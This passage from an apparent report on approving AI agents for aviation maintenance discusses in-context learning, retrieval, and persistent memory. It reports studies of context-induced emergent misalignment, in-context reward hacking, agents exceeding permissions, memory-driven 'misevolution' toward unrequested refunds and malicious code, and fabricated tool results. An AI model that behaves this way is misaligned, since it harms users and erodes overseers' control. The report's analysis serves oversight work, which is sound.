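A context does not retrain the model. One reason is that Δ*W* depends on the question, whereas retraining would produce one set of weights for all questions. Suppose another question gives *b* = (0, 1) alone and (0, 2) with the same context. The matrix above would leave *b* at (0, 1), so the formula gives a different matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

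The identity also holds for any context. A page of random characters would move *a* to some *a*′, and the formula would return a matrix for that too. It holds even for an untrained network with random weights. The derivation does not depend on whether *a*′ leads to a better answer, so the identity alone cannot show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that this form follows algebraically from adding changes together.

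Their experiments provide better evidence. They gave a trained transformer examples of a linear rule in its context, and separately fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, training it further so that its weights changed. The error on new questions fell in much the same way in both, and the weight changes implied by the context pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones from fine-tuning. They also looked for a single fixed weight change that would approximate the context's effect on all questions. In a one-layer model, a change fitted to 100 questions worked almost as well on other questions.

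For at least one small network, a developer could produce nearly the same behaviour by adding text to the context or by editing the weights. A check of the weights alone would block only the edit.

### Learning, or selecting something already learned

The "fromage" prompt suggests a more modest account, in which examples merely indicate which of its existing abilities the model should use. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made this precise. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how its text continues. To predict the text well, a model has to infer the concept. Given a prompt, it then in effect averages over concepts:

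p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

The paper uses an integral because there may be infinitely many concepts. Its example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Both "Polish" and "a physicist" would be true. Suppose that nine in ten such texts in training go on to the person's occupation and one in ten to the nationality, and that each example in the prompt is four times as probable under nationality. The odds on nationality start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9 (31%) after one example and 64 to 9 (88%) after three. After five, the probability of nationality is 99%. The model's predictions improve with more examples, but only because the examples narrow down which pattern from training the prompt follows.

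Xie and colleagues proved that such a model's predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, provided the prompt's concept occurs in training and differs enough from the others. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) calculated how many examples this takes in a similar setting, and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. These proofs concern idealised training data, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings.

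If examples only identify the task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. The models answered up to 26 sets of questions, such as whether a comment is hateful or whether two sentences mean the same. The researchers normally put 16 examples in the context, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. In nearly all cases performance fell by no more than five percentage points and stayed well above its level without examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested this way. The models apparently relied on the examples for the subject matter, the possible answers and the format, and otherwise used what they already knew.

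Min and colleagues conclude that whether the models learned new tasks depends on the definition of learning. Their results suggest that the models did not if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels in the examples, but that they did if it includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format and so predicting more accurately.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with newer models and as many examples as would fit in the context window. It also measures the probability each model gave to the correct label, which can drop a long way before the model's first choice changes. When the examples had been helping, random labels almost always made predictions worse, and the harm grew with model size and the number of examples. The typical probability of the correct label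 fell by about 40% for the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, on film reviews.

The researchers also built a task from private messages that two of them had sent each other, which no model could have seen in training. They asked models to identify who had written each message. The LLaMa-2 models did significantly better than guessing and improved as the context included more messages. Training may well have covered authorship questions in general, but it could not have covered how these two people write to each other.

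Kossen and colleagues also found limits. When they gave the models examples whose labels contradicted what the models had learned in training, the models stopped improving before they fully followed the new rule. The models also gave more weight to examples close to the question than to earlier ones, which an ideal learner would not do.

A model with no prior knowledge of a task depends completely on the labels. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer trained on an artificial task scored 78.3%, but shuffling the labels lowered its score to 49.6%, no better than chance.

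*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) addresses the question most directly, starting from a standard definition in learning theory. After seeing examples from one distribution, a learner must, with high probability, keep its error below a set bound on new inputs, which in this case may come from any other distribution. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner works or where it stores what it has learned. A frozen model with examples in its context could therefore qualify as a learner, and how well it learns has to be measured.

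De Wynter tested four models on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 examples in the context and 1.89 million predictions per model. One task was deciding whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros. The models averaged 94% in the best set-up for spotting a fixed pattern in a string, but only 61% for deciding whether one string was another reversed, where guessing would score 50%. When random words replaced the written instructions, accuracy started very low but came close to the usual level with enough examples. Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is, mathematically, a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one".

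The lack of robustness is a weak reason to deny that the models learn. Decision trees and the other simple methods that de Wynter used for comparison also lost accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in all but one task, and nobody doubts that a decision tree learns from its data. The models tested are also old (the newest are from 2024), and de Wynter left out those trained to reason at length before answering, expecting them to do better but still be brittle.

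Benchmarks have since moved from artificial strings to realistic documents. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge contained in the prompt, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. GPT-5.1, the best model tested at the time, solved 23.7% of them. That score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but every solved task is hard to explain as recall from training. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods for helping models with these tasks gave little advantage over supplying the whole text. The researchers traced 95.5% of the items they classed as specifications to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements, so the information needed for these items was seldom missing.

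These findings are compatible. Examples seem partly to identify which existing ability the model should use and partly to teach it something new, and the balance depends on the size of the model, the number of examples and how close the task is to anything in training. The difference matters less for approval than for theory. Selecting among existing abilities would be reassuring if someone had listed and tested them all, as with an adaptive controller whose settings stay within a tested range, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

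The list may also be far longer than the list of training tasks. Under the Bayesian account, a task with zero probability in training keeps zero probability however many examples the prompt contains. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that an agent may still be able to do such a task by combining parts it knows. For example, a thousand known operations can be arranged into a billion different sequences of three.

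### Hundreds and thousands of examples

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) at once. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) contrasts this with 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. If each example takes 50 tokens, the limit rises from about 40 examples to about 2,500.

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), mostly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The extra examples substantially improved results on many kinds of task, sometimes to a level comparable with fine-tuning. Enough examples also overrode preferences from the model's training that a few examples had left in place. Kossen and colleagues had not seen this in models with much shorter contexts, so the apparent limit on in-context learning in 2023 may have been partly due to prompt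 length.

More examples do not always help. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. On another set, Qwen2.5-7B scored highest with 256 examples, then slowly declined as more were added. De Wynter's models performed best with between 50 and 100 examples, but they were never given more than 100. An assessor who tested an agent only with a short context and a full one could measure both accurately and still miss better or worse performance at lengths in between.

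How much a model can learn from its context also depends on its training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model trained further to learn from many examples in the prompt, and compares it with the ordinary Qwen model and a random forest, a standard method that learns from tables of data by combining many decision trees. On sylvine, one of the datasets, accuracy changed as follows.

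| Examples | Random forest | Qwen | Model with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.9% | 60.7% | 55.7% |
| 64 | 88.2% | 61.0% | 80.8% |
| 256 | 90.6% | 65.5% | 85.6% |
| 512 | 90.7% | 59.9% | 84.0% |

Qwen hardly gained from the examples, while the model with further training improved by almost 30 points. On another dataset, the further-trained model's score rose to 96.3% with 256 examples, then fell to 82.2% with 512. Freezing a model's weights therefore fixes its capacity to change within a session, which an assessor can measure before approval. That capacity can differ greatly between models that look equally good on short prompts.

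### Changes that go beyond the task

Examples in a prompt can change how a model behaves on unrelated matters, as well as how well it does the task they illustrate. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without saying so, a narrow kind of bad behaviour, made it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Freezing the weights would rule out this kind of fine-tuning, because it changes them.

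Nikita Afonin and colleagues then looked for the same effect with the weights fixed, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). They filled the context with examples of bad advice on one narrow subject and asked three leading models about other subjects. With 64 examples, the models gave misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 58%. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning, in about two thirds of the misaligned cases they justified the harmful answer by taking on a reckless or dangerous persona.

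That last detail fits the Bayesian account well. A model trained on a lot of fiction and argument can produce many characters, and 256 pieces of reckless advice are strong evidence for a reckless one. The context may only be selecting a character the model could already produce, without teaching it anything new, but approval is meant to prevent this kind of change. However, the researchers wrote these contexts on purpose, and the 58% comes from their most extreme case. It is not known how often ordinary work fills a context with similar material.

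An agent can also produce the context that changes its behaviour. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an agent that had to increase engagement with its social media posts. It read its earlier posts, rewrote them to attract more attention and posted again. Over several rounds, the posts drew more engagement and became more toxic, which nobody had asked for. In another kind of loop, the agent changes its plan after an obstacle. For example, an agent paying a bill might get an insufficient-funds error and respond by moving money from another account without permission.

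A fixed set of test questions misses such effects, because the agent's tenth input depends on its first nine outputs. The bound on the runway detector's miss rate assumed independent test pictures drawn from the conditions of actual use. The agent's inputs have no distribution to draw from until it starts acting, and a different agent would produce a different distribution. A maintenance agent told to reduce delays could enter a similar loop if it saw after each decision that postponing a repair had saved time.

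### Drift in long runs

Agents now work through tasks of hundreds of steps, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure whether their behaviour changes along the way. Researchers usually call such a change drift. (EASA's model drift, by contrast, comes from changes in the world outside the model.)

To show drift, a study must find that an agent performs worse on late steps than on early ones, or that the accumulated context raises its failure rate. A high failure rate over long runs is not enough, because an agent with a constant 1-in-200 chance of breaking an instruction at each step will break it at least once in 63% of 200-step runs.

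Random variation also makes drift harder to assess. A model normally chooses each token partly by chance, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports single-turn experiments in which, at a temperature of 0.7, every repetition of a prompt could produce a different output. At a temperature of zero, the share of distinct outputs fell as low as 9%, so the outputs were still not fully repeatable. Without measuring this ordinary variation, nobody can tell whether a remedy has reduced drift or only hidden it. Researchers do not yet know whether long-running systems eventually stabilise or keep getting worse.

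*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (November 2026) examines agents that exceed their permissions while using tools over several steps. Each agent attempted each task four times to test whether violations were due to chance. When an agent overstepped at least once on a task, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its attempts at that task on average. If every attempt at every task had carried the same 30% risk, the figure would have been 39%. The violations are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and a tester who runs one of those tasks a few times will probably see them. But repetition alone cannot establish that an agent complied at first and changed during the run, because an agent that misjudged its permissions from the first step would produce the same pattern.

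*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) shows the role of context more clearly. Many of the agents moved away from their assigned goal under pressure from material in their context, although most of the models did extremely well on tests with a single question and answer. The study also warns that an agent may inherit drift when several agents work on one long task. Small changes to the standing instructions consistently changed behaviour. The study recommends monitoring what accumulates in the context and simulating long tasks before deployment.

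The most alarming figures have the weakest evidence. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift could reduce the success rate of multi-agent systems by 42% and more than triple the need for human intervention. These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of working agents, and they depend on its designer's assumptions about how agents degrade.

An agent can return to its starting point after a long run, which is convenient for testers. Once the scaffold discards the context, the next session begins with the same weights and instructions as the last, provided the agent saved nothing and the documents it consults have not changed.

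## Retrieval: behaviour that changes when the documents change

Discarding the context removes whatever a model picked up during a session, but while the same material remains in the agent's store, the agent can retrieve it in any later session where it is relevant to a question. A technician who once pasted fifty coded defect reports into a session could add them to the store instead. The agent could then use them to code cabin defects every day, for every technician, with the same weights as before.

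### How a question finds its passage

Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, often a paragraph or a page each. A second network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). It is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. The program then puts the few highest-ranked passages into the context with the question and the standing instructions.

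A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their entries. Suppose a question about tube fittings has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the store holds passages on tube fittings (0.8, 0.6), hose clamps (0, 1) and seat rails (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, so a program that passes on the best two leaves out the seat rails. (Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more.)

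A passage's rank depends on the other passages in the collection. If someone adds a bulletin with the vector (0.28, 0.96), its similarity is 0.936 and it ranks second. The passage on hose clamps then drops out of the context, although nobody has edited it, and an answer that relied on it may change.

### One page replaced

In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) built such an assistant for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. Its retriever treats each page as an image, so that it can also find diagrams, and passes the five highest-ranked pages to the model GPT-4.1. One test question was about the torque range for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts. The retriever ranked page 246 first, and the model used the table on that page to give the correct answer, 450 to 500 inch-pounds.

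Suppose the manufacturer issues a new page 246 (an invented revision) that changes the range to 400 to 450. The airline deletes the old page from the store and embeds the new one. Only two numbers have changed, so the new page's vector is almost the same and the same question still retrieves it. The model now answers 400 to 450, and tightening a fitting to 480, which was within the old limits, exceeds the new ones. The checksums of the weights file and the code have not changed.

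If the airline forgets to delete the old page, both versions will probably reach the context and the model may give either range. If the right page doesn't reach the context, the model may still answer. When Ha and colleagues asked how to remove a radio antenna, the retriever missed page 337, which has the procedure, but found the diagram on page 338. The model made up a plausible procedure from the diagram and left out the manual's first step, which is to turn the master switch off.

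Over 400 test questions, the retriever placed the correct page first about 69% of the time and among the top five about 93% of the time. For roughly a quarter of the questions, the correct page was in the context but ranked below first, so a new document could more easily push it out. The answers averaged 87% similarity to the reference text, but this figure is less informative. The correct torque answer scored slightly below that average, so a high score doesn't show that the number in an answer is right.

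### Controlled stores and open sources

In the earlier formula, a store that only people can edit is part of the input *x*, like a navigation database. Replacing page 246 is therefore an ordinary data update and is not learning under any of the three tests. Adding the fifty defect reports is also a data update, but it is harder to classify because the reports work through in-context learning and give the agent an ability it did not have.

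Who can change the store matters as much as what it contains. An airline can keep a store under control, so that a named person approves each change and every edition has a number. An agent that searches the web has no editions. Two technicians who ask the same question an hour apart may get answers based on different pages, and nobody at the airline will have decided on the change. The weights test doesn't detect this. The FAA's adaptation test does not clearly cover it either, since the change begins outside the system, but the result is the one the FAA wants to avoid: a version in service that nobody has tested. (If the agent itself writes to the store, the store is part of *m* and serves as the agent's memory.)

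### Data that may change after approval

Aviation has long had to deal with data that change the behaviour of approved equipment. The American standards body RTCA publishes DO-200B, the standard for navigation, terrain and airport data. Its European counterpart is ED-76A, which EUROCAE's *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024) updates as ED-76B. The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains how a supplier can use DO-200B to gain acceptance.

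The supplier and its customer agree on data quality requirements, which cover accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. For the start of a runway, they might specify how close the stored latitude must be to the surveyed one and how many digits it needs. The data then pass from the national authority that publishes them to a data provider, to the avionics manufacturer and finally to the airline. A supplier must confirm that incoming data are not corrupted, protect what it stores, and give the next user a way to check the delivery. It audits itself at least once a year. When it confirms an error that could affect safety, it reports the error within 72 hours.

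In return, the FAA accepts the supplier's process instead of approving each database, so new editions can go onto aircraft without change approval. Without an accepted process, an update that could affect safety may count as a change to the equipment itself.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, also covers parameter data items. These are sets of values that adjust a program without changing its code, for example to calibrate a sensor or switch on an optional function. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), an informal paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, describes an engine controller with a pressure sensor whose errors could make the engine flame out. Each sensor needs its own correction table, which the manufacturer loads during production. Thousands of tables are possible, so nobody could create them all before certification.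 Instead, the software requirements fix the size of the table and the range of its values, and engineers verify the program against those limits. The manufacturer later checks each actual table when it tests the finished controller.

A wrong value can be dangerous even when it is within range. A second paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), on two of DO-178C's objectives for such files, quotes the standard's text. The file must contain only elements that the requirements define. Each element must have the correct value, agree with the others and comply with its declared attributes. For software at levels A to C, verification must also cover every element in the file.

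Even data this tightly defined can expose a fault in approved software. On some Boeing 737s, the cockpit displays went blank when pilots selected an instrument approach to a particular runway at Barrow, Alaska. The FAA reported that the fault required certain software and a runway with a true heading of 270 degrees, and that only seven runways in the world had coordinates that triggered it. The FAA (2019) first required a flight manual change prohibiting pilots from selecting those runways. Boeing later wrote new software, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) addresses. The interim restriction was possible because a runway record consists of a few defined numbers, so investigators could list every record that caused the fault.

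### A field and a passage

A database field has one meaning, a type and a range. The program that reads a runway's elevation takes a number in feet, and its designers decided which calculations use that number. If someone typed "ignore the minimum altitude" into the field, the program would reject it.

A retrieved passage has no such restrictions. The scaffold joins the instructions, the passages and the question into one text, and the model processes all of it the same way. A manual page may contain a torque value, but it may also contain an instruction ("use the old limits on aircraft built before 1998"), solved examples, or an argument that a certain inspection is unnecessary. Any of these can affect the answer, and no separate program decides which of them should.

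A passage can also affect answers to questions it wasn't written for. The context for the torque question also contained pages 498 and 948, far from the right table, because the retriever always returned five pages. A data supplier can usually say which functions use a given field, but someone writing a manual page cannot say which questions will bring it into the context.

### What retrieval does to safety behaviour

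Researchers have mostly studied these wider effects by asking models harmful questions, which a safe model should refuse. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 such questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used another model to judge the answers. Eight of the models were markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Adding them raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers from 7 to all 16.

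Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when given those sets. In one case, a model turned a passage about police putting GPS trackers on cars into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, models added harmful details from their own training that were absent from their answers without documents.

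The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their documents, because the models with retrieval were told to answer from the passages. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the situations in safety training. If so, the instruction may be part of the cause. The effect also varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless documents.

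Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. In two of them, adding retrieval lowered refusals more consistently than moving from Wikipedia to the web did. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and either 55% or 82% with the web, depending on the scaffold. Llama 3.2 refused 98% without retrieval, 86% with Wikipedia, and 88% with the web in both scaffolds.

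The scaffold itself also affects the answers. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models real web pages related to harmful requests and scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page and answered in one step, and 2.44 when it fetched the same page before receiving the harmful request. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% over the baseline without retrieval. No attacker had altered the pages. However, the requests with a page told the model to answer from the page's content, so here too the wording may account for some of the increase.

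Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes more carefully. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models and chose the documents themselves, so the retriever's quality could not affect the result. The documents either contained the answer, covered the same topic without the answer, or were random and harmless. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly, which is not quite the share of harmful answers, because a correct answer may be a harmless historical fact.

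| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

In the judges' direct ratings of harmfulness, every model gave harmful responses most often when its context included the answer. Documents on the same topic raised the rate clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi, while the other three models stayed near their baseline or fell below it. Harmless documents can make a model less safe, but the effect depends on the model, so these results only partly support An and colleagues.

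The last column is the most relevant to the comparison with a database. Articles about gardens and birds made the models less likely to answer questions about weapons and fraud, partly because the models replied that the documents lacked the information. The change was in the safe direction, but the articles that caused it were unrelated to the questions.

Retrieved text can also affect the filters that developers place around a model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved text changed, on average, 10.9% of filters' verdicts on users' requests and 8.4% of verdicts on models' answers, mostly for the worse.

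None of these experiments involved a maintenance assistant, and most of the models were small or are now old. A request for a torque value is not a harmful question either. The results still matter for approval because they show that a test without documents is a poor guide to behaviour with them. Such a test can overstate the risk as well as understate it. An and colleagues found that most attack prompts that defeated Llama-3-8B's safety training without documents failed once documents were present.

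### What a controlled corpus restores

An airline could limit its maintenance agent's document store to approved manuals instead of connecting the agent to Wikipedia or the web. It could also have an engineer review every change, remove superseded pages, and give each edition a number and a checksum. Much of DO-200B would then carry over, including traceability, timeliness and protection against corruption. The system would also become testable again, because a given question always retrieves the same passages when the weights, scaffold and store are all fixed. An error rate measured on a fair sample of technicians' questions would then apply to that edition.

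*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2025) describes a stricter design, based on the rule that technicians must read the certified manual itself, not a model's version of it. The system finds candidate tasks from their titles and chapter headings. A language model then ranks up to 50 candidates but may output only a list of their numbers. If the list is invalid, the program uses the original ranking. The technician then opens the chosen procedure in the official viewer. In a trial with ten licensed technicians, the right task was among the first ten results in 179 of 197 searches, and a search took 18 seconds on average. Experienced technicians estimated that their usual method took about six minutes.

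Jo's system limits the model's output to a type and a range, much like a database field. A misleading title can hide the right procedure or put a wrong one first, but it cannot change a torque value. The drawback is that the system can only find pages, not answer questions.

An agent that reads the passages and writes its own answer lacks this protection, however well the airline manages the store. Reviewers who confirm that a page is true, current and from the right source still can't tell what the model will do with it alongside four other pages, and a 961-page manual has about 6.8 trillion possible sets of five. Most of those sets will never occur, but no declared range covers the ones that will. The Cessna assistant drew only on the manufacturer's manual and still left out the master switch.

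The engine controller's approval could cover correction tables that did not yet exist, because engineers had verified the program across the permitted values. No equivalent check exists for the text of next month's manual, so a correct new edition is not enough evidence that the agent's answers will be correct. The airline can retest the agent on each edition, but an accepted data process is valuable because it makes such retesting unnecessary for a navigation database.

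## Persistent memory: agents that learn from their own records

An airline can retest its maintenance agent on each new edition of the manuals because someone at the airline decides when an edition appears. With persistent memory, no one makes that decision. The agent adds entries to its own store after a job, often without anyone reading them, and uses them as guidance in later sessions.

### From one job to the next

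*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that starts empty and fills up as the agent works. When a task arrives, a program looks for notes from similar past tasks, using the same kind of vector comparison as document retrieval, and adds the best matches to the model's instructions. The agent then acts, for example by clicking through an online shop to find a customer's last order. Afterwards, a language model reads the record of what the agent did and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The system then extracts a few short notes, with strategies drawn from successes and warnings from failures, and adds them to the store. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself.

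Nobody supplies the right answers, so the notes depend on the labels. On a set of shopping tasks, the labelling model was right only 72.7% of the time. The agent's success rate hardly varied when Ouyang and colleagues simulated labellers with accuracies between 70% and 90%, although it was highest with perfect labels. An agent can therefore improve on average while its store contains lessons drawn from jobs that went wrong.

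Many systems also merge or delete old notes to save space. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that feedback on task performance favours notes associated with success, whether or not they are safe. If the system drops a note recording a safety constraint, later sessions have no sign that the constraint existed, and it stays lost until someone restores it.

### What agents write down

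The simplest record is the raw transcript of a job. It leaves nothing out, but it is long and most of it has no bearing on the next task. A workflow keeps only the sequence of steps from a successful attempt. A distilled strategy is more general still, such as a reminder to check that a list of orders is complete before answering. Ouyang and colleagues compared the three on web-browsing tasks, with these success rates:

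| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Workflows | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The weights are identical within each row. Strategies also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash repair real software, raising the share of problems it solved from 34.2% to 38.8%. Part of the advantage came from failed attempts. On the shopping tasks, strategies drawn only from successes gave a success rate of 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%. The workflow memory performed worse when failures were added to it.

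Another option is a running summary that the model rewrites after each task, but a rewrite can discard too much. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose summary had grown to 18,282 tokens by its sixtieth step, when its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the summary to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no memory.

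Their own system keeps a "playbook" of separate items instead. Each item has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into new items. Ordinary code then merges them into the playbook, so no single rewrite can wipe it out. AppWorld is a set of tasks involving email, files and other everyday applications. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on it rose from 42.4% to 59.5% when the system updated the playbook during the test, without access to correct answers.

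The agent could at least see whether its code ran. The same method lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labelling items in financial documents, which gave no such signal. It raised accuracy to 76.7% when the correct answers were available after each item. Whether memory helps or hurts therefore depends on the quality of the feedback the agent gets. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also revises the method by which the agent builds its context.

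Standing instruction files are the most direct form of memory, because the agent reads them in every session, not only when a search finds them relevant. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its core behavioural instructions in a file called SOUL, which it can edit. Commercial products have similar features. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reads a file of project instructions when it starts.

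### When outputs become inputs

Persistent memory is part of the agent's writable state *m*, unlike a manual that only people can edit. Today's output therefore affects tomorrow's *m*, which affects tomorrow's output.

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent starts out granting half of all refund requests. After 20 requests it has given 10 refunds, which customers rated 5 out of 5, and 10 refusals, which they rated 3. From then on, it chooses between the two in proportion to the total ratings stored for each. The totals are 10 × 5 = 50 for refunds and 10 × 3 = 30 for refusals, so it now grants refunds with probability

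50 / (50 + 30) = 62.5%.

At that rate, the next 20 requests bring 12.5 refunds and 7.5 refusals on average. The totals become 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 and 30 + 22.5 = 52.5, and the refund rate rises to

112.5 / (112.5 + 52.5) ≈ 68%.

Customers like refunds exactly as much as before, but the refund rate keeps rising because refunds produce more records of refunds. If the agent recalculates after every request instead of every 20, the rate reaches about 70% at the same point and 90% after roughly 800 requests. No weight has changed, and nobody at the airline has approved a more generous policy. The calculation leaves out the airline's interests because only customers give ratings.

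Either of two small changes would stop the rise. If people loaded the first 20 records and then closed the store to new ones, the rate would stay at 62.5%, and a tester could measure it. The rate would also stay there if the agent used average ratings instead of totals, because 5/(5 + 3) is 62.5% however many records there are. So with the same weights and the same customers, the policy can stay stable or drift depending on whether the code averages the ratings or totals them.

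Real agents rarely follow such a simple formula. A language model infers what to do from a few past cases, so its behavior can change more abruptly.

### Four routes to misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of agents that change for the worse as they try to improve themselves, which it calls *misevolution*. It describes four pathways, according to whether the agent changes its model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which it carries out steps and combines results). The table shows one result for each pathway, with the last column giving the rate after the researchers tried a simple remedy. Higher figures are safer throughout.

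| Pathway | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt software with hidden malicious code | not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Freezing the weights would block only the model pathway. The agent in the table, built on a small Qwen model, invented programming problems and trained itself on them. The problems contained nothing harmful, yet all the models that trained this way became less safe. One version for programming refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before the training and 0.6% after it. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered part of the loss.

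To test the memory pathway, the researchers had Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, work through 50 real software problems three times and write down strategies. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it for malicious code. The model refused far less often than before and fully complied with 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor fully succeeded. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as references rather than rules, full compliance fell to 13.1%. The prompt with memory was also much longer and urged the model to learn from past successes, so some of the effect may come from that wording rather than from the recorded strategies.

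A second memory experiment is closer to the refund example. The researchers wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, followed by a new request. The records favoured a shortcut, such as offering refunds or reassuring patients. In one customer-service case, the user only asked about the exchange policy, but the agent issued a refund. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

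Without the records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With them, in one run, GPT-5 responded unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. The reminder that memories are only references reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. Finance was the safest area for most models, perhaps because requests such as stealing a grandmother's savings trigger safety training more strongly than a request for a refund.

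The researchers also let one customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, testing it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that between those rounds it refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and then connected refunds with high ratings in general. A tester who stopped after round 50 would have had no warning of the collapse.

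Memory can also make an agent more likely to invent results when its tools fail. In 30 further cases, the researchers gave agents tools that did not work. Two models invented results in 60% or more of these cases without access to plans from earlier tasks, and each did so in three more cases with access.

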